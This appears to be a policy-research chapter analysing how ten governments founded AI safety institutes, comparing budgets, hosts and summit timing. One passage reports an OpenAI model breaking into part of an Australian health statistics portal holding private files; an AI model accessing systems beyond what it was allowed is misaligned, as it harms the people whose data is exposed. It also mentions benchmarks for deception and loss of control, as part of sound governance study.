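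The outcome also looks like a settlement between interest groups. The campaigners got half of what they had asked for. According to their press release, the Business Council of Australia was among those who had called for an institute. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, judged that the pause gave business what it wanted and that the plan went some way towards meeting union demands for workers to be central to the adoption of AI. Ayres promised unions an "important role". But no participant has described negotiating these things together, and the government could have made the same choices simply to please several groups, without a deal between them.

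Husic gave a different explanation, telling ABC News that the government had "blinked" and shelved the guardrails rather than provoke Donald Trump. *Treasury 'hard heads' holding back tech sector* (Brookes) reports that in August 2025, before the plan came out, he had blamed "hard heads" in the Treasury for holding back Australian technology. Both explanations could be true, but they support different accounts. Avoiding a quarrel with a powerful ally is a government's choice about the national interest, while a Treasury that wears down other departments fits the bargaining account. Husic knew the policy well, but he was out of the ministry when the government dropped it and had reason to resent the result. The department released its November briefing under freedom of information law, but it blacked out the passages about cabinet and much of the officials' advice, which might have confirmed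 or contradicted him.

The retreat ended in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government would legislate national standards for AI. He also set up an Office of AI in his department to carry them out faster. The standards described in *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, mainly concerned the power, water and location of data centres, and the rights of artists. The government promised to announce its safety priorities within weeks. When it did, the legal scholar Henry Fraser found that they were mostly initiatives that had been pending for months or years.

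The government learned in September that in June an OpenAI model had broken into a section of a health statistics portal holding private files. OpenAI reported the breach by writing to a general email address that officials checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). On 10 November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator that would be able to penalise companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. The institute would carry out the checks, and the bill would go to parliament in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

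If parliament passes the bill, the institute will complement regulation, with one body testing models and another enforcing the rules. The break-in is a good explanation for the parts of the plan on incident reporting and model checks, but it cannot explain the decision to legislate, which Albanese had announced two months before he knew about the break-in. He justified that decision by arguing that communities would not accept AI companies without a "social licence". Trump was still president in November, so if fear of provoking him had stopped the guardrails a year earlier, either the fear had faded or public alarm now outweighed it.

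The plan would give a small branch a much larger job. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the qualified people would come from. In its final report, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee recommended more money for the institute and evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems. Companies that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through other countries' institutes, which would spare Australia some of the work but make it more dependent on foreign testers.

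### Germany and Italy outside the network

According to CSIS, Germany and Italy were possible members of the network until September 2024, when the American government confirmed that Kenya would fill the final place for the time being. The two governments may have declined, or the United States may have preferred an African country to more European ones. Their absence from the network does not show that either decided against having an institute, then or in the next two years. Four explanations for staying out seem likely, though comparisons with other countries limit how much each can explain.

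Germany and Italy belong to the European Union, whose AI Office already represented it in the network. Relying on that office would have saved money and avoided duplication. The AI Office may have made national institutes less necessary, but France, also an EU member, still joined the network in its own right.

Germany and Italy may also have waited because their national cybersecurity agencies could have taken on some testing without a new institute. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could have done the same, but Britain still founded an institute. Supporting this explanation would require evidence that the German or Italian agency was testing frontier models, or that a minister had argued it could.

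Coalition politics might have delayed a decision in Germany, where three parties with different priorities shared power. The government's collapse cannot be the reason, because it came in November 2024, two months after the United States had settled the membership. Italy's coalition was stable that year. Responsibility for AI may also have been spread over too many ministries, but Japan divided it among many and still opened an institute eight weeks after its prime minister asked for one.

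These comparisons show only that none of the four conditions is enough on its own to prevent a government from creating an institute. Any of them might still have mattered in Germany or Italy in combination with something else, but it is unknown which, if any, did.

### Why inaction is hard to explain

The three accounts are harder to test when a government founds no institute, because there may be no budget, host organisation or founding date to check them against. All three can explain the lack of an institute equally well, so an investigator needs to know what officials proposed and what happened to the proposal.

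| Account | Why there is no institute | Records that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational-policy | The government judged that the benefits did not justify the cost | A paper comparing an institute with the alternatives and advising against it |
| Organisational-routines | No agency had the skills or procedures that would have led it to propose one | Years of plans and budget requests from the relevant agencies that never raise the idea |
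| Bargaining | Ministers or agencies blocked each other | A proposal from one ministry, with objections from another |

Even a full archive could be misleading, because officials who expect a rival ministry to block an institute may never write the proposal. Their files would then look the same as those of an agency that had never considered an institute. Interviews could distinguish the two cases if the officials would admit that they had given up without proposing one.

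Because the Australian Senate ordered the government to hand over its documents on the cancelled AI advisory body, the public knows how many people applied, how long the selection took and what it cost. The documents also show that the government told officials to blame the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI" for the cancellation. That explanation would fit almost any decision about AI, and the government may have had other reasons, since it had to tell officials which one to give. Records of the cabinet's discussions would be better evidence. Australia normally opens cabinet records after twenty years, so those from 2025 should become public in 2046.

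## China, France and India: networks of existing bodies

China, France and India each announced an AI safety institute in the two weeks before the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Each country put existing laboratories, universities or agencies under a common name and left most of the work to them.

| | China | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | IndiaAI Safety Institute |
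| Announced | February 2025 | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| Members | Eight universities, laboratories and think tanks | Four public bodies | Partners recruited through an open call |
| Coordinating authority | Reportedly the National Development and Reform Commission | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, in a leading role | IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics and IT ministry |
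| Who does the work | The members | The members | A "cell" at each partner |

### How China got an institute

China wanted to be included in the international network of institutes, which was due to meet for the first time in November 2024. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the Chinese agencies that deal with AI, foreign contacts said that China would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. If the organisers did set that condition, they did not apply it to everyone, because Kenya and Australia joined without an institute.

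Some of China's best-known scientists also wanted an institute because they were worried. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, told a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reported that he and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, publicly called for an institute that month so that China could take part in the network. The Communist Party's leaders also adopted a five-year programme in July that included a system for supervising AI safety, though they did not say which risks they had in mind.

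Several groups then tried to become China's AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and was written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It describes new institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. One contender was Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who leads the Beijing institute. In September 2024 he showed a slide at the United Nations that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute.

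CnAISDA appeared online the following February under the Chinese name on Zeng's slide. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) listed eight members and noted that they did not include the Beijing institute or its Shanghai counterpart. Zeng was on the association's list of experts, but he came from the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which was a member. He may have been describing a plan that others had already agreed on, or officials may have taken the name of his project and left out the Beijing institute.

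The other members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and two bodies under the industry ministry. One of the ministry's bodies, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), already tested AI models. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, mainly supports industry, for example by coordinating the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues found it the most surprising member and suggested that it might provide administrative support or represent developers.

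No body on the list answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator has written most of the country's binding AI rules, and it requires developers to register certain models and have them tested before release. Its tests have mostly covered politically unacceptable content, although in the past two years the regulator has begun to address cyberattacks and other dangers. China already had compulsory testing, which Britain and the United States lack, but it had no organization to represent it at a meeting of AI safety institutes.

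### How far CnAISDA speaks for China

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented the association in Paris and wrote that it had been "established with government support". Its other leading figures are also close to the government, though they do not run ministries. President Xi Jinping sent Yao a public letter of praise, and Xue Lan, who heads a Tsinghua institute on AI governance, advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

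An official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the powerful economic planning agency, later publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up to the Carnegie study. Sheehan was told that the association comes under the NDRC but is not formally part of the government. Foreigners who talk to CnAISDA can therefore expect officials to hear about it, but they cannot treat its experts' statements as state commitments.

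The association's main purpose seems to be diplomatic. In 2025 its website existed only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. The document it presented in Paris proposed making the United Nations the central forum for AI governance, with the world's institutes organising discussions and sharing good practice. It also proposed early warning thresholds for systems that might threaten human survival, so a text with official backing reflected the scientists' fears.

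Within China, CnAISDA gives its members more standing when they advise the government. In 2025 it had no budget, research team or staff of its own. The association barely meets the definition of an AI safety institute because it does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

China sends somebody more senior to negotiate with other governments. A vice premier represented it at the Paris summit. After Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to begin talks on AI, Sheehan advised the Americans to deal with the NDRC, the internet regulator and several ministries, depending on the subject. He mentioned CnAISDA only in passing and doubted that it had any power beyond that of its members.

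### What the association and its members have produced

CnAISDA's own output has consisted mainly of meetings. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to the *Special Edition* newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It also reissued voluntary safety commitments that an industry alliance linked to CAICT had published seven months earlier. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed the original. The new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and severe risks, but DeepSeek did not sign it.

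The association was still active a year later. On 18 July 2026 it organised a closed workshop in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure for more than 70 people, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) described CnAISDA as "representing China" and reported that speakers presented work on testing and standards by Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory.

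By then China had another organisation for AI diplomacy. Two days before the workshop, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, had founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that such a body would replace CnAISDA as China's main way of engaging other countries on AI. The new organisation may well get more of Xi's attention, but China can use both because the new one is for governments and CnAISDA brings together researchers. CnAISDA also has no budget, so keeping it costs China very little.

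The association's members still do the technical work. In February 2026 CAICT expanded a safety benchmark that it first released in 2024, before the association existed. The new version covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* noted that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these subjects, and that CAICT usually publishes its results without naming the models. In 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published a more ambitious study, which assessed Chinese and foreign models for severe risks. The laboratory ran its tests with free software from the British institute.

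New work on standards went to a committee under the internet regulator rather than to CnAISDA. In March 2026 the committee, TC260, set up a working group on AI safety. The group's chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai laboratory, and its four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity response team, a research institute of the police ministry and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology. Zhou and the vice-chair from CAICT are also among CnAISDA's leaders, so the regulator evidently welcomed their expertise.

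### France: four agencies with different skills

Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, according to Indiplomacy, a news site. France was about to host the Paris AI summit, so it had good reason to want an institute to present there. It didn't need the institute to join the international network, because it was already a member.

France's INESIA coordinates the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms for regulators. The government did not create a new legal entity for INESIA. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) described its mission as bringing together existing national specialists.

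These four bodies have complementary skills. Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a chatbot could help someone break into a hospital's computers. ANSSI knows how such attacks work, LNE knows how to design a test that gives the same result when repeated, and Inria can investigate why the model behaves as it does. According to LNE (2025), by early 2025 LNE had more than 15 years' experience of measuring AI systems and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations in language, image processing and robotics. A separate laboratory would have taken years to build up those skills and would have had to recruit from the same small group of specialists.

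LNE's evaluations show that France had testing experience to draw on, but almost all of them predate INESIA. INESIA adds something only if it gets its members to do work that none would have done alone, such as jointly testing a new model and publishing the results. A budget it controls would help, because otherwise every joint project competes with the members' existing duties.

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, has a leading role in INESIA. ANSSI is part of that secretariat, so one of the four members answers to the office that helps coordinate all of them. If INESIA's work came to concentrate on cybersecurity, that might reflect evidence of danger or the secretariat's own interests. To tell which, it would help to know how the partners divided the work and whether LNE or Inria objected.

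The government also wanted the French to use AI with confidence. Its strategy paper, the Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), mentions INESIA after a plan for public discussions of AI in cafés and presents the institute as a way to create trust. The paper also calls INESIA the first of its kind in Europe, which is true only if Europe means the European Union, since Britain had opened its institute more than a year earlier.

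### India: a hub with partners

India was one of more than 20 countries that endorsed the role of AI safety institutes in a ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) took this as a sign of political appetite for an Indian institute. The government presented the safety institute at the end of January 2025, when the electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also announced that more than 18,000 graphics processors would be available for AI work in India (IndiaAI, *India Takes the Lead*, 2025).

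The pairing suited the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that runs the institute. The Mission dates from March 2024 and aims to strengthen India's position in AI and spread the benefits across Indian society. Its official call for partners gives the institute the job of developing "indigenous" safety research and approaches that are relevant to the developing world. This agenda can lead to useful safety work, because a test written in London may miss a model that behaves safely in English but gives harmful medical advice in Tamil. It is less likely to lead to tests for loss of human control. Singer and colleagues noted that neither India nor France discussed that danger when announcing its institute.

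India chose a "hub and spoke" design, with the Mission at the centre and universities, companies and other partners taking on projects around it. Unlike the Chinese association, the Indian institute therefore has an obvious head. The ministry invited proposals until 9 June 2025, and each successful applicant was to set up its own "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", according to the funding website fundsforNGOs. If a partner does poor work, the ministry can give the next project to someone else, but a researcher who depends on the ministry for projects may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses it.

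That December the Mission and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, a leading engineering university, held a conference on safe and trusted AI in Chennai. It was one of the preparatory events for the AI summit that India hosted in 2026, and the Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025) described the aim as "safe, trusted, and inclusive AI". In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported that tools and frameworks were still in development. The institute was then more than a year old, and the British one had published tests of several companies' models by that age, though setting up a dozen university cells takes time.

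### Why choose a network?

On the rational-policy account, a government would form a network to use scarce experts efficiently. It would pick members for their skills, leave out those that added nothing, and have the rest share tools and staff. France comes closest, because its four agencies do different things.

The Chinese association's members have overlapping skills. It includes an industrial body with little experience of AI but leaves out the Beijing institute, which appears to run safety tests of Chinese models. CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory still have separate testing programmes. This looks like an inefficient way to organise tests. But if the government mainly wanted a counterpart to foreign institutes, the association was a sensible choice, because it did not require paying for a new agency or restricting Chinese companies. Whether the rational-policy account fits China therefore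 depends on what the government wanted. The English-only website and the launch in Paris both suggest that its goal was diplomatic.

The organisational-routines account holds that a network appeals to its members because they can carry on as before. In *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest (2024) had identified most of CnAISDA's future members as bodies already doing work similar to that of the British and American institutes. The members continued this work after February 2025. CAICT revised its own benchmark, and the regulator added a working group to its existing standards committee. The account describes this aftermath well but is weaker at explaining the decision to set up an association, because the members' routines would have been just as safe without one.

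On the bargaining account, a network is a way to avoid naming a winner. Singer and colleagues favour this explanation for China, where creating a single institute would have meant choosing one contender and offending the others. It fits the lack of a director at the launch and the treatment of Zeng, who lost his institute's claim but got a place for himself. It fits India less well, because the ministry ran the hub from the start and openly selected partners. The ministry was therefore choosing winners, though it could choose many.

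China's laboratories and universities seem to have competed to be the institute, and most of them got a share of the role. Sheehan was also told that parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. If the association does come under the NDRC, then the NDRC won that second contest. The network form may have made this outcome easier for other agencies to accept, since the industry ministry kept control of its two member bodies and the regulator kept its tests.

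Imitation could also explain the form, though China is very unlikely to have copied it from France or India. Singer and colleagues write that CnAISDA followed the approach of Canada, France and India. Canada's example was available in time, but the French and Indian announcements came only days before CnAISDA appeared, and Zeng had used the word "network" four months earlier.

Evidence of a failed takeover would best distinguish the explanations. If the industry ministry had proposed CAICT as the sole institute and other agencies had blocked it, the bargaining account would be hard to reject. An official paper written before the decision, comparing the cost of one laboratory with that of a network, would support the rational-policy account. Evidence that nobody seriously considered a single institute because every agency put forward its existing programme would support the organisational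 account.

Later events could also help show why China has a network. Suppose one of the rival Chinese laboratories closed and another became clearly dominant. If the government had kept a network to avoid picking a winner, it would no longer need one and might make the dominant laboratory the national institute. If the network survived because it was cheap and convenient for diplomacy, little would change.

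### Evidence from a closed government

The Chinese government rarely publishes the arguments behind its decisions. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries, but it never announced this. Outsiders learned of it from conversations and from clues such as the order of signatures on new regulations, where the NDRC began to appear second in 2023. A quarrel over a small association could therefore easily leave no public record.

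An example with invented numbers shows how little a lack of evidence proves. Suppose an investigator initially thinks it equally likely that rivalry did or did not shape a government's decision. If it did, the chance of a public trace is 60 per cent in an open government but only 10 per cent in a closed one. Neither government produces false traces. The investigator then looks for a trace and finds none.

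| | Rivalry, but no trace | No rivalry, so no trace | Updated probability of rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open government | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.70 = 29% |
| Closed government | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.45 / 0.95 = 47% |

The open government's silence should considerably lower the investigator's estimate of the probability of rivalry, but the closed government's silence should hardly change it. This does not make rivalry likely in the closed government's case, because the investigator only assumed the initial probability of 50 per cent, and a lack of evidence cannot raise it.

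There is some evidence of bargaining over CnAISDA because foreign researchers interviewed people who knew about the decision, and they described competing bids. The French and Indian announcements are weaker evidence because they describe only cooperation, as announcements usually do. This does not necessarily mean that China had more rivalry, since similar interviews in Paris might reveal an argument between ANSSI and LNE that no press release would mention.

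The reports on China also have weaknesses. Sheehan was passing on what others had told him, and he warns that turf wars there are "really hard to understand from the outside". People in China who talk to foreign researchers about AI safety often belong to the group that wanted an institute, and they may overstate their part in getting one. The sources may also overlap, since the AI Frontiers article and the Carnegie study have the same authors, who thank Sheehan for commenting on their drafts.

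Overlap between sources matters because repeated hearsay can look like confirmation. Suppose a report of rivalry is three times as likely if the rivalry was real than if it wasn't. Starting from 50 per cent, one such report raises the probability of rivalry to 75 per cent. A second, independent report would raise it to 90 per cent, but if both reports came from the same person, it should stay at 75 per cent.

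Outsiders can also check the membership list, the NDRC's apparent ownership and the spread of posts in the regulator's new working group more easily than accounts of private meetings. These are consistent with agencies bargaining over shares, but they support that explanation only modestly, because officials who wanted every kind of expertise represented might have produced much the same lists without any dispute. Evidence that an agency had asked to chair the working group and been refused would be much stronger.

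## What explains creation: the cases compared

Between November 2023 and November 2025, ten national governments each announced an AI safety institute, or something they presented as one. The institutes' budgets range from nothing to about $88 million a year, and their hosts include a standards agency and a university. The European Union's AI Office is not in the table because it is a regulator and no single government controls it.

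| Country | Announced | Host organisation | Legal form | Annual budget, US$ million | Staff | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Nov 2023 | Science ministry (DSIT) | Executive decision | 88 | Over 100 technical, perhaps 200 in all | Google DeepMind, American-owned |
| United States | Nov 2023 | Standards agency (NIST) | Executive decision | 10 | 20 to 25 in 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others |
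| Japan | Dec 2023 | Information-technology agency (IPA) | Executive decision | 2.5 for fiscal 2024, 59 for fiscal 2025 | About 30 | None |
| Canada | Apr 2024 | Industry department | Executive decision | 7.2 | Missing | None |
| Singapore | May 2024 | University research centre | Executive decision | 7.7 | Missing | None |
| South Korea | May 2024 | State-funded laboratory (ETRI) | Executive decision, in a statute since 2026 | Missing | Missing | None |
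| India | Jan 2025 | IndiaAI Mission | Executive decision | Missing | Missing | None |
| France | Jan 2025 | Four public bodies | Executive decision, no legal entity | Missing | Missing | Mistral, behind the leaders |
| China | Feb 2025 | Eight member bodies | Association outside government | 0 in 2025 | 0 in 2025 | DeepSeek, Alibaba and others |
| Australia | Nov 2025 | Industry department | Executive decision | 5.2 | Missing | None |

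The conversions use US$1.33 and A$1.90 to the pound and ¥150 to the US dollar. Canada's C$50 million (about US$36 million) covers five years, or about US$7.2 million a year. Australia's institute gets about A$7.5 million (US$5.2 million) a year.

The British figure of £66 million comes from DSIT (2025) and covers the 2025/26 financial year. The ministry planned £60 million for each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". The £240 million that ministers announced in 2025 was therefore the total for those four years, and slightly less per year than in 2025/26. HM Treasury did not say what period the extra £120 million announced in October 2026 would cover. If spread over three years, it would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million.

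Estimates of the British institute's staff range from roughly 100 to more than 200. The lower estimate may count only technical staff, since DSIT reported just over 100 of them in its accounts for 2025 to 2026.

### Does the money follow the national stake?

If governments match spending to what they have at stake, countries with large AI industries should have the best-funded institutes. Private investment is one measure of an industry's size. According to slides from Japan's Cabinet Office, private AI investment in 2024 was $109.08 billion in the United States, $9.29 billion in China, $4.52 billion in Britain, $2.89 billion in Canada, $1.51 billion in Australia and $0.93 billion in Japan.

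Britain spends $19.5 million on its institute for every billion dollars of private investment (88 ÷ 4.52), more than 200 times the US figure of about $92,000 (10 ÷ 109.08).

The order of the countries is kinder to the rational-policy account. A rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

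Here n is the number of countries. With China excluded and Japan's 2024 budget used, the two rankings of the remaining five countries differ only in the order of Britain and the United States, which swap first and second place. The squared differences sum to 1 + 1 = 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.90. Only five of the 120 possible orderings would fit at least this well. But the result depends on which figures are used.

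| Figures used | Countries | Sum of squared differences | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's 2024 budget, without China | 5 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Japan's 2025 budget, without China | 5 | 16 | 0.20 |
| Japan's 2024 budget, China counted as zero | 6 | 24 | 0.31 |
| Japan's 2025 budget, China counted as zero | 6 | 40 | −0.14 |

None of these rows is clearly the right one. Japan's 2025 budget includes outside research on robots, and counting China as zero leaves out what the association's members spend on testing. The result swings from 0.90 to −0.14 depending on these two debatable figures, so the test is inconclusive. Only Britain, the United States and Japan have usable staff numbers, and those come from different years, so they don't help either.

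A country might also need an institute because its people depend on foreign models. According to the same Japanese slides, 35 per cent of people in Germany and 9 per cent in Japan used generative AI in 2023, and 73 per cent of German companies and 47 per cent of Japanese companies used it at work. By these measures Germany had more reason to found an institute, but Japan was the one that did.

EU membership distinguishes countries with institutes from those without better than private investment does. Of the 15 countries in the investment chart, eight of the ten outside the EU appear in the table of institutes, compared with one of the five EU members, France. Sweden attracted almost as much private investment as Britain but isn't in the table. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* includes Germany and Israel in a second wave of emerging institutes, and counting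 them would raise the totals to nine of the ten non-EU countries and two of the five EU members. These are small numbers, but the gap makes sense if most EU members left the work to the AI Office.

### Do institutes resemble their hosts?

The organisational-routines account predicts that an institute's main work will resemble what its host did before. France, China and Singapore can't be used to test this, because their institutes consist of bodies that already existed. Too little is known about the Canadian institute's work to include it, which leaves six cases.

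In four of the six cases, the institute's work closely matches that of its host organisation. NIST had long run voluntary tests of facial recognition software, and its AI centre runs voluntary tests of AI models. The centre had completed more than 40 by May 2026 and had started an initiative on standards for AI agents, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Japan's IPA wrote security guides for companies, and much of the work J-AISI reports concerns guides, standards and conformity assessment (checking that a product meets a standard). South Korea's institute does research inside a research laboratory. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, distributed the Indian institute's work through an open call for partners.

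The Australian institute's work partly matches what the country's industry department did before. The department was used to consulting and advising, as the institute does, but had no laboratory for testing frontier models. Britain does not match, because DSIT had hardly any earlier work to compare. It was founded on 7 February 2023, eleven weeks before the government announced the taskforce that became the institute (DSIT, 2026).

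The prediction holds in four of the six cases. That count overstates the host's influence, because governments choose hosts for what they can already do. Raimondo argued for NIST on those grounds. The more informative cases are those in which a government wanted something its host was not equipped to deliver. Japan's founding paper listed test methods among the institute's tasks, but two years later the Cabinet Office complained that the institute had produced only guides. The American centre adapted better, although its host's earlier work included ranking facial recognition software. Edwards reports that the centre's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

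An institute's host may also affect how quickly it starts work. In 2024, Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* counted the days from each body's announcement of its senior leadership. The British body had published a progress report by day 81, and the American one had hired Paul Christiano by day 74. The EU's AI Office, which grew out of existing institutions, still had no head for its safety unit after 104 days. But Singapore also reused an existing body, which had already tested a frontier model by then.

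### Did the summits cause the decisions?

| Country | Announcement | Nearest summit or network meeting | Days apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | At the summit | Bletchley, 1–2 Nov 2023 | 0 |
| United States | 1 Nov 2023 | Bletchley | 0 |
| Japan | 21 Dec 2023 | Bletchley | 49 |
| Canada | 7 Apr 2024 | Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | 44 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Seoul | 20 at most |
| South Korea | At the summit | Seoul | 0 |
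| India | End of Jan 2025 | Paris, 10–11 Feb 2025 | Under 14 |
| France | 31 Jan 2025 | Paris | 10 |
| China | Feb 2025 | Paris | Under 14 |
| Australia | 25 Nov 2025 | Network meeting in San Diego, Dec 2025 | Under 30 if it met before Christmas |

Eight of the ten announcements fell within 30 days of a meeting, seven of them near one of the three summits. The three two-day summits, with 30 days on either side of each, cover 186 of the 823 days from October 2023 to December 2025, or 23 per cent. If governments had picked their dates at random, about two of the ten announcements would have fallen that close to a summit.

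Australia's announcement is weaker evidence because it counts only if network meetings are included, and including the three in San Francisco, Vancouver and San Diego brings the covered share of the period to more than 40 per cent.

The clustering shows that summits affected the dates, but several governments had been preparing for months. A summit probably fixed the day, and perhaps the label, for what France, India, China and Singapore had already begun. In France, two of the four bodies that later made up the institute announced a joint evaluation programme in May 2024, and that autumn CSIS predicted that an official institute might follow at the Paris summit. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reported that India had announced public consultations on an institute by October 2024. A Chinese scientist presented a "network" at the United Nations in September 2024. Singapore's centre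 dated from 2022.

A summit could have led a government to create an institute even if preparations began well before it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that governments agreed at Bletchley to hold a series of summits, so an official drafting plans in the autumn of 2024 may have been preparing for Paris. South Korea's decision is the most likely to have been caused by a summit, because the country was hosting one and had no institute to show.

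The 30-day count also leaves out Japan, which acted 49 days after Bletchley, though the summit probably did matter there. In its account of the founding, Japan's Cabinet Office wrote that the summit had prompted Britain and the United States to set up institutes and that Japan had then set up its own. Using opening dates would also change the count, because Canada and South Korea both opened their institutes in November 2024, the month of the network's first meeting.

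### Whether, when, in what form and at what size

No single account has to explain all of a decision, and the best explanation changes with the part of it in question.

The rational-policy account best explains whether a government founded an institute. Most EU members had the EU's AI Office to do the work for them, while most other countries with sizeable AI industries founded an institute. But policy diffusion is also part of the explanation, since in 2024 nobody could show that institutes made AI safer. Some of that diffusion was competitive. The Centre for Future Generations thought that each country's wish to shape international AI governance in its own way had encouraged the spread of institutes. American technology companies made a similar argument to Congress in October 2024, pointing out that other nations were setting up their own institutes. France fits the rational-policy account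 worst, because it founded an institute even though it could have relied on the AI Office.

The bargaining account explains timing slightly better than the others. Allison thought that deadlines and outside events force busy people to settle questions they would otherwise leave alone, and a summit is a deadline that a head of government can't easily miss. A summit also involves the leader, whose attention can end an argument between ministries. Outside China, though, hardly anyone has described such an argument over founding an institute, and a fully united government might also save an announcement for a summit to get foreign press coverage. Australia fits worst, because it belonged to the network for a year without an institute, then announced one to suit domestic budget and policy deadlines.

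The organisational-routines account is most useful for explaining the form institutes took. Governments put institutes in organisations that already did something similar, and the institutes' work stayed fairly close to what those organisations knew. None of the ten legislatures passed an act establishing an institute before it was announced, which suggests that governments used whatever they could set up quickly under existing powers. Britain fits the account worst, because it built a start-up inside a ministry that was only weeks old. China's network is also better explained as a settlement among rivals than as a product of routine, though its members kept their own routines.

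The size of the institutes is the hardest feature to explain. Those of Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United States each receive between $5 million and $10 million a year, yet private AI investment in the United States is 72 times that in Australia (109.08 ÷ 1.51). Governments seem to have funded a small specialist office of roughly the usual size rather than working out how much testing they needed. This favours the organisational-routines account, though imitation would produce the same pattern.

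Britain is again the worst fit, with a budget nearly nine times the American one. Sunak's personal interest explains the large initial budget better than any routine does. Later funding was more ordinary. DSIT planned £60 million a year for four years, and ministers departed from that plan only after a summer of serious incidents.

Japan moved from the bottom of the range almost to the top with a single supplementary budget. Evidence of danger does not fully explain the jump, because that budget came months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Mythos probably did influence the revised AI plan of July 2026, which called for a substantial expansion of the institute's capabilities, according to Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*.

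### How much ten cases can establish

The ten decisions were not independent. British and American officials announced their institutes at the same event, and later governments knew about the earlier institutes. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in 1889 that societies with the same custom might have copied it from one another and so should not count as separate evidence.

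The test of timing depends heavily on whether announcements around the same summit count as separate decisions. If ten governments had chosen their dates independently and at random, the chance of seven or more falling near a summit would be about 0.2 per cent. If the announcements around each summit count as one decision, there are six decisions (Bletchley, Seoul, Paris, Japan, Canada and Australia), of which three fall near a summit. The chance of three or more doing so at random is about 13 per cent. The right figure is probably between the two, because the Paris summit may have led India, France and China to act sooner without making their announcements a single decision.

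The budget figures don't cover quite the same things either. The American figure leaves out a loan and whatever the NSA spends on testing models, and members of the French and Chinese bodies fund much of the work from their own budgets. The table also includes only governments that acted or claimed to, so it cannot show what the others were thinking.

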